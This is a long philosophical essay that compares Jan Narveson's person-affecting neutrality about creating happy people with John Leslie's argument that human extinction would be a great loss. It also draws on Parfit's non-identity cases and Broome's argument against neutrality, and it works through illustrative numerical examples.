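# John Leslie against Jan Narveson: would human extinction be bad if it only kept possible people from existing?

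## Narveson's argument that possible people give us no duty to continue the species

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will exist and who they will be. One of its questions is whether human extinction would be bad if everyone now alive lived out a good life and no one came after them. Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher who taught at the University of Waterloo, has argued since 1967 that the people who would have come later give us no moral reason to call it bad. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph and the author of *The End of the World* (1996), a book on the risk of human extinction, holds that it would be a very great loss.

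A merely possible person is someone who would exist if we acted one way and will never exist if we act another way. If humanity ends with us, everyone who would have lived in later generations is a merely possible person. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total, whoever has it. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, adds that a new person improves the outcome to the extent that their life is better than a neutral one, apart from anything they do for others. On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement.

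The procreation asymmetry is a pair of claims that most people find natural: expected misery is a reason not to create a person, while expected happiness is no reason to create one. Narveson was the first to discuss it, according to Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). McMahan named it in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981).

### The objection and the premise about duty

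Narveson first made this argument to defend utilitarianism, roughly the theory that we ought to promote happiness and reduce misery. His article *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (*Mind*, January 1967) responds to the common objection that if utilitarianism is correct, we are obliged to have as many children as possible, so long as each would have more happiness than misery. Critics thought this absurd, but Narveson thought they had misread the theory.

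Narveson first distinguishes what he calls the direct effects of a birth, which are its effects on the person born, from its indirect effects on everyone else. Indirect effects include the parents' joy and the good the child might go on to do. The objection is about direct effects only. Few people would deny that a child who will help others is, to that extent, worth having, and Narveson suspects that the objection looks plausible because people confuse the two kinds of effect.

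Narveson also argues that the objector is wrong to think utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, by whatever means. On his reading, the classical utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, wanted everyone to be as happy as possible. The logical form of this view is a conditional: if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. It implies nothing about how many people there should be.

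Narveson's argument depends mainly on a premise about duty. To say we have a duty to do something is to say we may not do the opposite. For a utilitarian of Narveson's kind, only an act's effects on other people could make it impermissible, so for every duty we must be able to say "on whose account the duty arises". If we can't point to anyone whose happiness the act would raise or lower, we may do as we like.

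Narveson's argument excludes only merely possible people, those whose existence depends on what we do. Some early readers thought it dismissed future people. Derek Parfit corrects them in a note in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), explaining that we can have duties on account of people who do not exist yet, as long as their existence does not depend on what we do. For example, someone who buries a bomb timed to explode in a hundred years can injure people who are not yet born.

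Narveson supports the premise with an argument about names. Suppose someone reasons that a certain person should be brought into the world because that person would have a happy life, and we try to identify that person by name. Narveson argues that "Hiram Jones ought to be born" makes no sense. Either the name refers to someone who is born at some time, which leaves nothing to decide, or it refers to no one and so is not a name. Hitler's mother could later ask whether to spank Adolf, but before conceiving him she could not have asked in the same way whether to give birth to Adolf. A description avoids this problem. "Someone should be born who would bring peace to the world" is intelligible and might state a good reason for having a child, though the reason lies in an indirect effect.

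This is not enough, as the article concedes. The sentence "Our child, if we had one, would be very happy" also uses a description, and the effect it mentions is direct. To block the inference from this to "we ought to have the child", Narveson has to show that the child's happiness is not an increase in anyone's happiness.

### Fervia, and the child who cannot be happier for being born

Suppose a hundred people have an average happiness of 1, and a new child would have a happiness of 2. The birth raises the average to 102/101, or about 1.01. Has the general happiness gone up?

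Narveson answers with a story about a country called Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly: a city on Mars, full of extremely happy Martians, will soon become part of the country. Average happiness will rise, but no one who was a Fervian when the king spoke will be any better off, and the Fervians would be right to feel cheated. Between the promise and the result, the word "Fervians" has come to include the Martians. Narveson holds that the parent who appeals to the rising average commits the same fallacy.

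The story is hard to fault as an objection to judging by average happiness. It is a weaker objection to the total view, because the Martians exist and are happy whether or not Fervia annexes them, so annexation adds no happiness to the universe. A believer in the total view can agree that the king is ridiculous and still say that a birth is different because it does add happiness.

Narveson further argues that a birth does not increase anyone's happiness. Leaving indirect effects aside, it does not make anybody who already existed happier. Nor does it make the child happier, because "happier" is a comparative, and the child can be compared neither with himself before he existed nor with some other self. Narveson concludes that increasing happiness gives us no moral reason to bring the child into existence.

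Parfit noticed that the passage treats two arguments as one. The first is that we cannot compare a life with non-existence. If that were so, we could not benefit people by saving their lives either, which is hard to accept. The second is that if the parents had not conceived, there would have been no person whom they failed to conceive. This is true, but it shows at most that not conceiving harms no one. When the parents do conceive, there is somebody to refer to, and whether they have benefited that person remains an open question. Narveson can leave it open only if an act cannot be wrong unless it makes somebody worse off.

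### Smart's two universes and the comparison with promises

A supporter of the total view might grant all this and still ask whether the world would be better with the happy child in it. In 1961 the Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had made the case by comparing two universes, one with a million happy beings and the other with two million, each exactly as happy as those in the first. Average happiness is the same in both, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Smart could not help preferring the universe with two million, and admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise.

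Narveson replies that Smart did not know how to argue because there was no moral argument to make. He considers preferences about population size a matter of taste, except where size indirectly affects how well people live. Anyone is free to like a full universe, but that preference cannot give us a duty to fill it.

Smart's defenders will not accept that their preference for the second universe is a taste. They think that universe is better because two million beings enjoy their lives in it, and they would say their preference responds to that fact. Narveson calls the preference a taste because he again relies on the premise that every moral reason depends on someone who would gain or lose.

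Narveson's other reply compares our duties towards people to promises. We ought to keep our promises, but nobody thinks that we ought therefore to make as many as possible. Likewise, we have duties towards people once they exist, but it does not follow that we should create people in order to have more duties. Narveson also argues that the opposite view leads to an absurdity. In a universe where everyone is perfectly happy by their own efforts, no one ever has a moral reason to do anything. If occasions for duty were good, that universe would be worse than one containing sufferers whom others could relieve.

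The absurdity is real, but probably no utilitarian is committed to it. The total view favours happiness, so it implies that a universe of people who are perfectly happy without help is as good as any other of its size. The comparison with promises is the better of the two points, and it explains why a child's claims on its parents begin only once the child exists. Whether it shows more than that depends on what one already thinks about the value of new lives. Other things equal, making and keeping a promise leaves the world no better than never making it, but those who see value in an extra happy life deny that the same is true of a birth. McMahan makes this point against Gregory Kavka, who had used the analogy with promising while also holding that extra happy people are a good thing. Narveson denies that extra happy people are a good thing, so he is at least consistent, and Frick later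 built a full theory on the parallel.

### Why misery counts and happiness does not

So far the argument seems to prove too much. If birth cannot make a child happier, it cannot make a child more miserable either, so a couple who know that any child of theirs would live in constant pain have no reason, for the child's sake, not to have one. Narveson thinks they have a duty not to, and he derives it from the logic of general duties.

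A duty such as "relieve suffering" has the form "for every person, if that person is suffering, relieve the suffering." This is logically equivalent to "for every person, either that person is not suffering or we relieve the suffering." We therefore comply if there is no sufferer, or if there is one and we help. We break the duty only if somebody exists who is suffering and whom we have failed to help.

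Suppose one couple, the Joneses, could have a happy son but decide not to. Even if they had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, they would not have broken it, because there is no son whom they have failed to make happy. Another couple, the Smiths, know that any child of theirs would inherit a painful lifelong disease, and they have a child anyway. That child is miserable, and they could have prevented the misery. The Smiths have broken a duty that they could have fulfilled by having no child. On Narveson's argument, having no child never breaks a duty, so the Joneses have broken none.

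The derivation is valid, but it assumes that our duties have this conditional form and concern how we treat whatever people there are. A duty to bring about the greatest total happiness does not have that form, and the Joneses would break that duty by staying childless even though nobody could complain. So the derivation cannot show that the total view is false.

McMahan, reviewing a later version of the theory, identified a second assumption: an act cannot be wrong unless there is, or will be, some actual person for whom it is worse. This explains both halves of the asymmetry, because conceiving a miserable child is worse for that child, while not conceiving a happy one is worse for nobody who ever exists. Narveson sometimes says that every duty must be owed *to* someone, but McMahan objects that before conception there is nobody to whom the Smiths could owe a duty not to conceive. Narveson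 instead needs the weaker claim that whoever breaks a duty thereby wrongs someone.

This fits badly with the claim that birth cannot be a benefit or a harm. Once the Smiths' child is born, no one can relieve his pain, so they could have prevented it only by not having him. To count that as a failure towards the child is to treat never existing as something that would have spared him, which is very close to the comparison Narveson called nonsense a few pages earlier. He sees the difficulty and replies that giving birth does not itself inflict misery, though parents in a slum will go on to inflict it by underfeeding the child and exposing him to disease. This reply deals with the slum but not with the inherited disease, where the parents can be faulted only for not preventing the misery. McMahan argues that Narveson could have the whole asymmetry if he gave up the claim that conception neither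 harms nor benefits and relied only on whether anyone would exist to complain. He would still have trouble with choices between different possible children, which Parfit had already pressed against him.

Narveson also concludes that utilitarians have no duty to make everyone as happy as possible, because having nearly any child would break it, since the child would foreseeably fall short of the greatest possible happiness. Yet at the start of the article he stated the classical view as "everyone should be as happy as possible." He seems to end with a narrower theory, in which the duties that bear on having children are mostly duties to prevent and relieve suffering.

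### From having children to the end of the human race

In the last section of the article, Narveson considers the indirect effects of population size. An advanced economy needs a fairly large population, but too large a population strains the food supply. Crowding also deprives people of solitude, while too sparse a population leaves them without concert halls. He concludes from this that people have a duty not to have children who would be miserable or would substantially lower the happiness of others, and he allows that the public may prohibit births in such cases.

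Narveson can think of only one case in which there might be a duty to have children. If the existing population would suffer unless it grew, one could perhaps require people to have children, and punish those who could comply but do not. He expects such cases to be extremely rare.

If births stopped tomorrow, the last generation would grow old with no one to nurse them, produce their food or keep the power on. Narveson's exception would then apply to almost everyone of childbearing age, for the sake of people already alive. The thought experiment at the head of this section avoids this complication by stipulating that everyone alive has a good life to the end. A sudden catastrophe is a different case because it would kill existing people, which every person-affecting view condemns.

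Setting such harms aside, Narveson asks in the article's closing paragraph whether there is "any moral point in the existence of a human race, as such". He answers that a universe containing people would not be morally better than one containing none, "at any rate on utilitarian grounds". We might well prefer the universe with people in it, not least because we could not live in the other one, but this preference is of the same kind as Smart's. Questions of duty come up only where there are people to have duties towards.

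This claim is stronger than anything the article has argued for. The arguments about on whose account duties arise, and about how duties are broken, concern what we must do, while the closing paragraph is about which universe is better. Frick distinguishes a normative asymmetry, about our reasons for creating people, from an evaluative one, about whether creating them makes the world better or worse. Someone could accept that nobody has a duty to have children and still think an empty universe would be worse. To rule this out, Narveson has to assume that an outcome can be morally better only if it is better for someone, which believers in the total view deny.

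### The slogan and a worked example

Pummer, in *Adding happy people*, traces Narveson's best-known sentence, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," to page 80 of *Moral problems of population* (Narveson 1973), published in *The Monist*. It does not appear in his 1967 article. Broome (2005) also quotes the sentence and calls the thought behind it the intuition of neutrality, which he shares but has long argued against. Looking back in *Population and Having Children Now* (2017), Narveson gives much the same contrast as the main point of the 1967 article, though there he applied it only to what utilitarianism requires, while the "we" of the 1973 sentence is not limited to utilitarians.

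Pummer, who thinks the slogan is false, points out that a great many happy people could exist in the future. He argues that if morality favoured making happy people, we would therefore have an overwhelmingly strong reason to see that our descendants settle other planets, whereas if Narveson is right, we have very little reason to do so.

An example with invented figures illustrates the difference. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, and humanity will end with them unless they adopt a policy that lowers each person's well-being by 1 unit. If they adopt it, there will be ten more generations of 8 billion people, each with a life worth 50 units. The policy would add 80 billion lives and 4,000 billion units of well-being, while the people now alive would lose 8 billion units. The table shows this case first and then three variations, with results in billions of units.

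| What the policy does, at a cost of 1 unit to each living person | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Secures ten generations of good lives (50 each) | +3,992 | −8 |
| The same, and each living person gains 3 units from knowing that humanity will go on | +4,016 | +16 |
| Raises ten generations who will exist anyway from 49 units each to 50 | +72 | +72 |
| Brings about ten generations of miserable lives (−50 each) | −4,008 | −4,008, or −8 if birth cannot harm |

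In the first case, the living could each give up all 50 units of a good life and the total view would still count the policy as a net gain of 3,600 billion units. On the person-affecting view, a loss of even a hundredth of a unit would be too much. In the third row, where the same people will exist either way, the two views give exactly the same figure, so their disagreement does not come from caring less about the future as such. The fourth row is the case of the Smiths' child multiplied by 80 billion. Narveson gets the answer he wants there only by counting the misery of people whose birth, on his own account, did not make them worse off.

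The second row matters most for extinction. There the person-affecting view favours the policy, but only because the living care about what comes after them. If they cared less, the result would change. In *On the survival of mankind*, Narveson (1983) likewise describes survival as an interest that human beings share rather than something they owe. He finds no obligation to prolong the species in theories that base morality on agreement or individual liberty, because people who do not exist can neither enter a social contract nor hold rights against us. He finds none in person-affecting utilitarianism either. Humanity goes on because people choose to have children and want there to be a future. He concludes that nobody may impose eugenic programmes, or other control over reproduction, for the sake of the species. In 1967 he had been willing to consider compulsion, but for the benefit of people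 already alive.

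## Leslie's case that the end of humanity would be a loss, and Narveson's later position

In 1983, the year of Narveson's essay on the survival of mankind, John Leslie published the opposite view in the journal *Philosophy*. In *Why Not Let Life Become Extinct?* he argues that Earth would be "sadly underpopulated" if everything on it had died, against two groups of opponents. One holds that the absence of life could not be sad, a pity, or less than ideal, because nobody would be there to be sad about it. The other thinks an empty Earth would be preferable, since living can be nasty.

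These opponents cannot both be right. If an empty Earth is no pity because nobody is there to regret it, then presumably it is no improvement either, because nobody is there to be relieved. People who would prefer an empty Earth because of the suffering on an inhabited one assume that the two can be compared, even though the empty one contains nobody. Leslie makes the same comparison and concludes that the inhabited Earth is better.

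Narveson is closer to those who say there would be nobody to be sad. In a note, Leslie charges him and the philosopher Trudy Govier with "moral indifference" towards happy people who are merely possible "rather than likely to exist". Leslie therefore did not make the mistake of some early readers, who thought Narveson dismissed everyone in the future. Narveson's point was that nobody would be worse off in an empty universe. He never argued that such a universe is all right because nobody in it would be sad. A man who grows up in a cellar and never learns what he has missed may feel no sadness about it, yet he is much worse off than he could have been. This example, which is not Leslie's, refutes the view that a thing is bad only if somebody minds it, but it does not refute Narveson's view, because the man in the cellar exists.

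### The case as premises

Leslie returned to the question in *The need to generate happy people* (1989), a five-page article in *Philosophia*, and in the ethics chapter of *The end of the world* (1996). His case has three premises. The first is close to his own wording, but the other two are reconstructions from his titles, his notes and reviewers' accounts of the chapter.

- *Loss without a loser*: an outcome can be bad although nobody exists in it to miss what is absent. This paraphrases the opening of the 1983 article.
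- *Parity*: if the misery a possible person would suffer counts against creating them, the happiness they would enjoy counts in favour. This is reconstruction.
- *Creation*: lives worth having are worth bringing about. This too is reconstruction, though the title of 1989 already speaks of a "need" to generate happy people.

Narveson's closing paragraph of 1967 depends on the assumption that one universe can be morally better than another only by being better for someone. Leslie's view that there can be a loss even when nobody suffers it contradicts this assumption. He had his own reasons for rejecting it, since he had been publishing since 1970 on the theory that the world exists because it should, in articles such as "Ethically Required Existence". If it was good that there should be a world before anything existed, that goodness cannot have depended on anyone who stood to gain. However,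 few readers share this metaphysics, and it gives the others no reason to reject Narveson's assumption.

Nearly everyone would prefer an empty planet to one full of people in torment, although nobody would be on the empty planet to benefit. Narveson can agree without crediting the empty planet with value, because he would say that the tormented people's complaint settles the matter. So Leslie has some support from intuition for rejecting Narveson's assumption here, but he does not refute it.

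Leslie says average utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise average happiness, has a "fatal defect" because it gives no reason to double a population if everyone in the larger one would be exactly as happy as before. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) derives principles from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Leslie complains that Rawls noticed the defect but passed over it because contract theories like his own share it. Average utilitarianism also cannot rank an empty world, because the average happiness there is zero divided by zero. In *The Long View*, a review of Leslie's book, Reilly (1998) reports that Leslie also particularly criticises Rawls in the ethics chapter, because fairness among whatever people there are does not imply that a large population is better than a small one, or than none.

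Doubling the population raises the same question as Smart's choice between universes. Narveson thought preferring the fuller universe was only a matter of taste, but Leslie thinks its being better is a fact about value that any acceptable theory has to fit. Calling the defect fatal will therefore persuade only people who already side with Smart. Reilly also admired the book's argument against David Hume's theory of ethics, which traces moral judgements to sentiment. Hume's theory is the right target, since Narveson's reply to Smart works only if the preference for a fuller universe is merely a sentiment.

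Parity is meant to counter the procreation asymmetry. Knutsson (2016), in an essay on whether an empty world could be better than a populated one, quotes a remark of Leslie's that can support Parity. Leslie remarks that philosophers discussing whether a benevolent God made the universe regularly say that our world might have negative value because of all its misery (p. 172). If misery can bring the value of a world below zero, it looks arbitrary to deny that happiness can bring it above. Some philosophers do deny this, or come close to denying it. In a 1978 passage that Knutsson translates, the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström sees no great difference between ten and a hundred completely happy generations before humanity dies out, but a substantial one if the generations are unhappy.

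Narveson can answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that a miserable person exists to complain, whereas nobody exists to complain when a happy person is never created. The argument from parity therefore begs the question against him when used alone. It has more force when combined with his own claim that being born neither benefits nor harms the child. If he accepts that claim, he ought to count both the child's misery and its happiness, or neither.

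The creation premise goes beyond parity, because it makes the value of a life a reason to create one. Leslie cited a theological debate on this point in 1983. Robert Adams had argued in 1972 that a God who created our world instead of the best possible one would wrong nobody, neither us nor the better-off beings left uncreated. Richard Swinburne agreed, and approved the idea that a creator is blameless as long as the creatures' lives have a value above zero. Adams's argument has the same structure as Narveson's and the same limit, since it shows at most that God wronged no one, and creating the better world might still have been better. Reilly noticed that the 1996 chapter also makes this connection, moving from the question whether we should ensure that less-than-blissful societies exist in future to how a good God could have made an imperfect world.

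Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, a critical notice sympathetic to the main thrust of Leslie's book, objects that Leslie neglected the repugnant conclusion. This conclusion, which follows from the total view, is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. If every life worth having is worth bringing about and the values simply add up, Leslie is committed to it. He must have known of the problem, since Parfit (1984) thanks him for comments on a draft of the whole of *Reasons and Persons*, the book that made the repugnant conclusion famous. The objection is fair against the total view, but a case against extinction needs only the claim that a long future of good lives is better than no future, and one can believe that without any view on how to trade numbers against quality.

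### Why the chapter is in a book about risk

Leslie's *The End of the World* consists mostly of a catalogue of ways humanity might die out and the doomsday argument, a separate probability argument that our place in the order of human births should make us expect a shorter future than we otherwise would. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduces the catalogue in "Apocalypse sooner or later", his 1996 review in *Times Higher Education*. It runs from nuclear war and asteroids through "Unwillingness to rear children" to a group headed "Risks from philosophy". That group includes threats associated with religions, Schopenhauer's pessimism, the prisoner's dilemma and negative utilitarianism, the view that what matters is reducing suffering, not increasing happiness. Painless extinction would completely satisfy a negative utilitarian. Leslie was inclined to give humanity perhaps a 70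 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries.

In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) again counts among the dangers the arguments of philosophers who "see no duty to keep the human race in existence", alongside germ warfare and runaway greenhouse warming. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) urges readers to resist philosophers who argue that extinction "would be no tragedy".

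By Reilly's account, the reasoning is that humanity's survival may depend on somebody deciding in favour of it. Leaders may have to choose whether to answer a nuclear first strike, or whether to accept large costs now to limit global warming. Population policy could also affect survival, though more slowly. Leslie calculated that the human race would be extinct by 2400 if it had Germany's birth rate. If the people making such choices consult the leading ethical theories and find no reason in them to prefer survival, they may not choose it.

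This causal claim is weakest for births. Narveson remarked in 2017 that people all over the world have chosen smaller families because of their economic circumstances, not for the reasons philosophers give them. The claim is more plausible for governments, which ask what is worth paying for, although neither Reilly nor Bracewell mentions a decision swayed by a philosopher's argument. Even if the argument is dangerous, it may still be sound. If Narveson was right in 1967, the extinction his argument might help cause would not matter morally, apart from the harm to people already alive.

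Leslie writes that "scores" of his fellow philosophers see "no moral call" to make sure that humanity goes on (p. 184). Georg Henrik von Wright, the Finnish philosopher who succeeded Wittgenstein at Cambridge, answered in 1997 that he could not find it "scandalous" (in Knutsson's translation) that some philosophers do not think they can say it is good that humanity survives.

This defence is modest, since von Wright defends philosophers who hesitate but does not say that they should answer no. He also addresses a different question from Leslie's. He writes about whether survival is *good*, while Leslie complains about people who hear no moral *call* to secure it, and someone could easily think survival good without feeling morally called to secure it.

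Knutsson goes much further than von Wright. He argues that we should try to make the future less bad instead of making sure that there is one, because every further generation is another chance of something much worse than an empty world. He is willing to compare a populated world with an empty one, so he doesn't object to the idea of a loss that no one suffers. But he doubts that future lives would, on balance, be worth having, and Leslie's premises cannot settle that because they apply only if those lives are good.

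### Narveson fifty years on

Narveson had abandoned utilitarianism several decades before he returned to the subject in *Population and Having Children Now*. He does not mention Leslie there. His opponents are philosophers who would restrict births for the sake of the poor or of future generations, and David Benatar, who argues that it is always better never to exist.

Narveson asks whether the fact that a child would be happy is, as it stands, a good reason to have it, and answers "of course!" He says the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing, and suggests that readers of his earlier papers may have misunderstood him. But misunderstanding alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since in 1967 he concluded that the child's happiness gives us no moral reason to bring it into existence.

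Narveson still holds that birth gives the child nothing, since nobody exists beforehand to receive anything. So when he now calls a new life good "in and of itself", that good cannot be a benefit to the person who lives it. This is very close to what Leslie had been saying since 1983.

But Narveson then asks why the goodness of good lives should matter to us, and he allows only two sorts of answer. The first is that parents and benevolent people like there to be happy people. The second is that new people usually benefit those around them. This is the indirect effect of 1967, when he worried about the food supply, but by 2017 he thinks that people create resources, so that more people generally means more for everyone. Leslie would want a third answer, that good lives ought to matter to us whether we like them or not. Without it, Narveson's concession is reduced to something close to the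 old reply to Smart. Narveson's two passages are hard to reconcile, and he does not say which should take precedence.

Narveson also changed his view on the other half of the asymmetry. In 1967 he held that a child's expected misery was a reason not to have it and could create a duty not to. In 2017 he asks whether the expectation of bad results can "yield a block against child production" and concludes that it cannot. He relies on the old point that before birth there is nobody with whom the child could be compared. He does think that parents who have a child whose care they cannot pay for act wrongly, or at least irresponsibly, because the costs then fall on other people.

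Narveson allows an exception in passing. When parents can foresee that a baby will have a horrible disease that will also kill it soon, "the case is different". He doesn't explain the difference, and on his own account of harm there should be no difference, because that baby also has no earlier state to be worse off than. He had the same problem with the Smiths' child in 1967 and has not solved it.

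Narveson ends up siding with Leslie against Benatar. Benatar argues that those who never exist are deprived of nothing, while those who do exist suffer serious harms. Narveson accepts both claims but asks, "If the good outweighs the bad in a life, why isn't that good enough?" Leslie could have asked the same question of the people who think life is too nasty to continue.

### A bad outcome and a duty to prevent it

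Narveson can grant so much about value because he now divides morality into two departments. Some moral directives tell us what it would be good or virtuous to do, and society backs these with praise and blame. It backs others with punishment. He thinks we may force people to have children, or stop them from having any, only if their choice would "work ill" for actual persons. The happiness or misery of the possible children does not justify force in either case. He suggests that his position might not rule out utilitarianism, depending on how one interprets it, and the division is meant to show how.

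The dispute involves at least four claims: that extinction would be bad, that its badness gives us a reason to prevent it, that we have a duty to prevent it, and that others may enforce that duty. Leslie's wording covers the first three. In 1983 he calls an empty Earth "sad" and "a pity", in 1989 he writes of a "need" and in 1996 of a "moral call", and in 1999 he complains about philosophers who see no "duty". His premises lead directly only to the first two claims. To show that we have a duty, he needs a further principle, for instance that we must prevent very great losses when we can do so with moderate sacrifice.

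Narveson rejects any such principle, and by 2017 his reasons have little to do with possible people. He denies that we have a general obligation to promote happiness at all. He says a couple may put having their own children, or even building a summer cottage, ahead of helping the suffering and the oppressed, who certainly exist, because failing to benefit people is not the same as harming them. So he would deny an enforceable duty to keep humanity going even if merely possible people counted as much as anyone else. A reader who thinks we do owe help to the starving cannot use this argument and would have to rely on his 1967 one, in which he tried to show that possible people in particular have no claim on us.

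Leslie and Narveson would still disagree about a last generation who have all they need into old age and who all prefer, cheerfully and without pressure, to have no children. On Leslie's premises, these people are letting something of enormous value be lost, and they have a strong reason not to. Narveson writes that human life "can and should continue, where desired", but in this case nobody desires it and no actual person suffers from the decision. He could say at most that someone more benevolent would have wanted human life to continue. Leslie's premises do not require him to force these people to have children, so the two might well agree on what a government may do. They disagree about whether the goodness of future lives gives people who do not care about it a reason to have children.

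Some philosophers who start from Narveson's slogan do not agree with him that extra good lives are a good thing. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) defends "restricted neutrality", the view that the slogan holds as long as no other outcome would have been better still for the people added. She thinks some restriction of this kind is critical because Broome's argument shows that Narveson's unrestricted version fails.

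## Can the person-affecting view be repaired?

Narveson's slogan also faces two objections that don't depend on Leslie's argument. Parfit argued that most large choices change which people will exist, so even a disastrous choice may be worse for nobody. Broome argued that adding a person cannot be neutral in the way the slogan requires. Several philosophers have tried to answer these objections while keeping the idea that we have no duty to create happy people, and some end up agreeing with Leslie about extinction.

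### Policies that harm nobody

Parfit compares two policies. Under the Short Term Policy, life is slightly better for about three generations, worse for the fourth and much worse for several after that. The Long Term Policy avoids this decline.

The two policies also lead to different people, which raises the non-identity problem. A child conceived two months later would be a different child, and a major policy affects who marries whom and when couples conceive. Parfit remarks that even a fuel crisis alters the timing of many conceptions. After enough generations, nobody alive under the Short Term Policy would have existed under the other one. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. The people alive now gain a little, so on a person-affecting view the Short Term Policy is better, and the collapse doesn't count against it at all.

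It also means that the total view and the person-affecting view no longer agree on raising ten later generations from 49 units to 50. If the policy changes who is born, those generations' gains no longer count under the person-affecting view, and only the 8 billion units that the living lose do.

Narveson replied by adding the principle that people who can choose which child to have should have the happier one. This gives the right answer, but McMahan objects that it is a concession to the impersonal theory Narveson rejects, since parents who ignore the principle make nobody worse off. Narveson says that the child they have is worse off than the other child would have been. McMahan finds it hard to see why that matters to a theory about effects on particular people.

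Peter Singer proposed a different repair, based on how many people will exist rather than who they are. We work out how many people will exist whatever we do, and judge each policy by the welfare of that many of its best-off people. Parfit shows that this gives circular rankings of some growing populations, and that the only way to avoid this is to assume that people could choose to have no children at all. On that assumption, the number of future people who will exist whatever we do is zero, so the principle has no one to apply to and gives no guidance when extinction is an option.

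In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) strengthened the objection by comparing two women. Any child of Sarah's would have a good life but die at forty. Clare would have such a child if she conceived now, but if she waited two months she would have a different child, who would live to eighty. Most people think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare does not wait, the two women treat their children in the same way. Clare's act is wrong because of the child she could have had, who never exists. Narveson's premise that every duty arises on someone's account rules out this explanation.

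The non-identity problem doesn't show that extinction would be bad, because there are future people under both of Parfit's policies, and Clare will have a child either way. Someone could accept that it is better for whoever exists to be well off and still not care whether anyone exists. But Parfit's cases do support Leslie's claim that there can be a loss without a loser, and so undermine Narveson's reason for saying that an empty universe could not be worse.

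### A thousand years and no children

Parfit's 2017 article opens with a case about extinction. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and after we die human history ends. Parfit asks whether that would be bad, and whether we would have acted wrongly.

Nobody in this story dies early or against their will. On a person-affecting view, the outcome is much better than the alternative, because everyone alive gains some nine hundred years. Parfit thinks this view is deeply, though not obviously, mistaken, because of what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

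On the total view, the choice is wrong only if humanity would otherwise have lasted long enough. Eight billion people living a thousand years each would have 8 trillion years of life, while an ordinary generation of the same size, living to eighty, has 640 billion. If every year is equally good, the long lives contain more good in total unless at least twelve more generations would have followed ours. Parfit expects far more than twelve. But a reader who would still be troubled by the choice if humanity otherwise had only two more centuries must have some reason besides the total.

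To explain why ending history would be worse, Parfit borrows McMahan's idea of an existential benefit. Suppose Sam will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. His life would be bad for him, even though never existing would not have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam. Parfit argues that if suffering can be bad for Sam without being worse for him than never existing, happiness can be good for him without being better for him than never existing. One outcome is then in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have benefited people, even if they are different people. Parfit calls this the Wide Principle.

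Parfit in effect argues for Leslie's parity premise. Narveson relied on "happier" being a comparative, but Parfit replies that something can benefit a person without making them better off than they would otherwise have been. The Wide Principle is still about what is good for people, but it counts the good of people who would exist only if we created them, which Narveson wanted the person-affecting view to exclude.

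Parfit makes a good case that ending history this way would be bad, but gives much less support to the claim that it would be wrong. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that an outcome can be worse though it is worse for nobody, but denies that an act can be wrong if it is worse for nobody. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some other act would be worse for nobody and would have no other moral flaw. This principle applies to Clare, if waiting would be no worse for her, but not to the people offered a thousand years, because each of them would lose most of that time by having children. Parfit also allows that we may sometimes be right to give existing people a smaller benefit even though things then go worse overall.

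### Broome's argument against neutrality

Neutrality about adding people is the claim that adding a person with a good life does not in itself make the world better or worse. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, observes that we constantly rely on this claim. When a government makes roads safer, economists count the lives saved but not the survivors' future descendants, whose total well-being will generally be far greater than the survivors' own.

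Neutrality could mean that adding a person is exactly as good as not adding them. Broome argues against this reading. Suppose there is one person, whose life is worth 4. On this reading, adding a second person whose life is worth 1 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding her with a life worth 4. The two enlarged populations must then be equally good. But they contain the same two people, and the second is better off at 4 than at 1 while the first is unaffected, so the population where she has 4 is better. Neutrality therefore cannot mean "equally good", except perhaps at a single level of well-being.

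A more promising idea is that the two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Two ways of adding people can both be incomparable with adding nobody, even though one is better than the other. Broome's objection to this version compares three outcomes.

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

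C is better than B, because it has more well-being and shares it more equally. C is not better than A, because it differs from A only by a neutral addition. If B were better than A, C would also be better than A, since C is better than B. So B is not better than A. Yet B gives the first person 2 extra units and otherwise only adds someone whose existence was supposed not to matter. A gain combined with something neutral ought to be a gain. Broome calls such neutrality greedy, because the neutral addition cancels a real good.

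Greedy neutrality also cancels harms. Harvard University's *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, a summary of one of his lectures, describes how added well-being can "swallow up" a loss to existing people. Broome thinks that once we give up neutrality, we cannot even be confident that global warming is bad, because its effect on the number of people might outweigh tens of millions of deaths. He still gives up neutrality, because greedy neutrality would not let us ignore changes in population either.

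An invented example shows how greediness affects the comparison between survival and extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, the 8 billion people now alive have lives worth 50 each, and so do 80 billion people after them. A catastrophe would take 10 units from each living person and leave no descendants. Everyone, including Narveson, wants to say that survival is better. In a third outcome, the living lose the same 10 units, but the 80 billion people after them have lives worth 60. This is better than ordinary survival, since ten people gain 10 units for every one who loses 10. But it is not better than the catastrophe, because it differs only in adding people. So ordinary survival, which is worse than the third outcome, cannot be better than the catastrophe either. Someone who holds a view meant to put existing people first can then no longer say that cutting all those people's lives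 short is worse.

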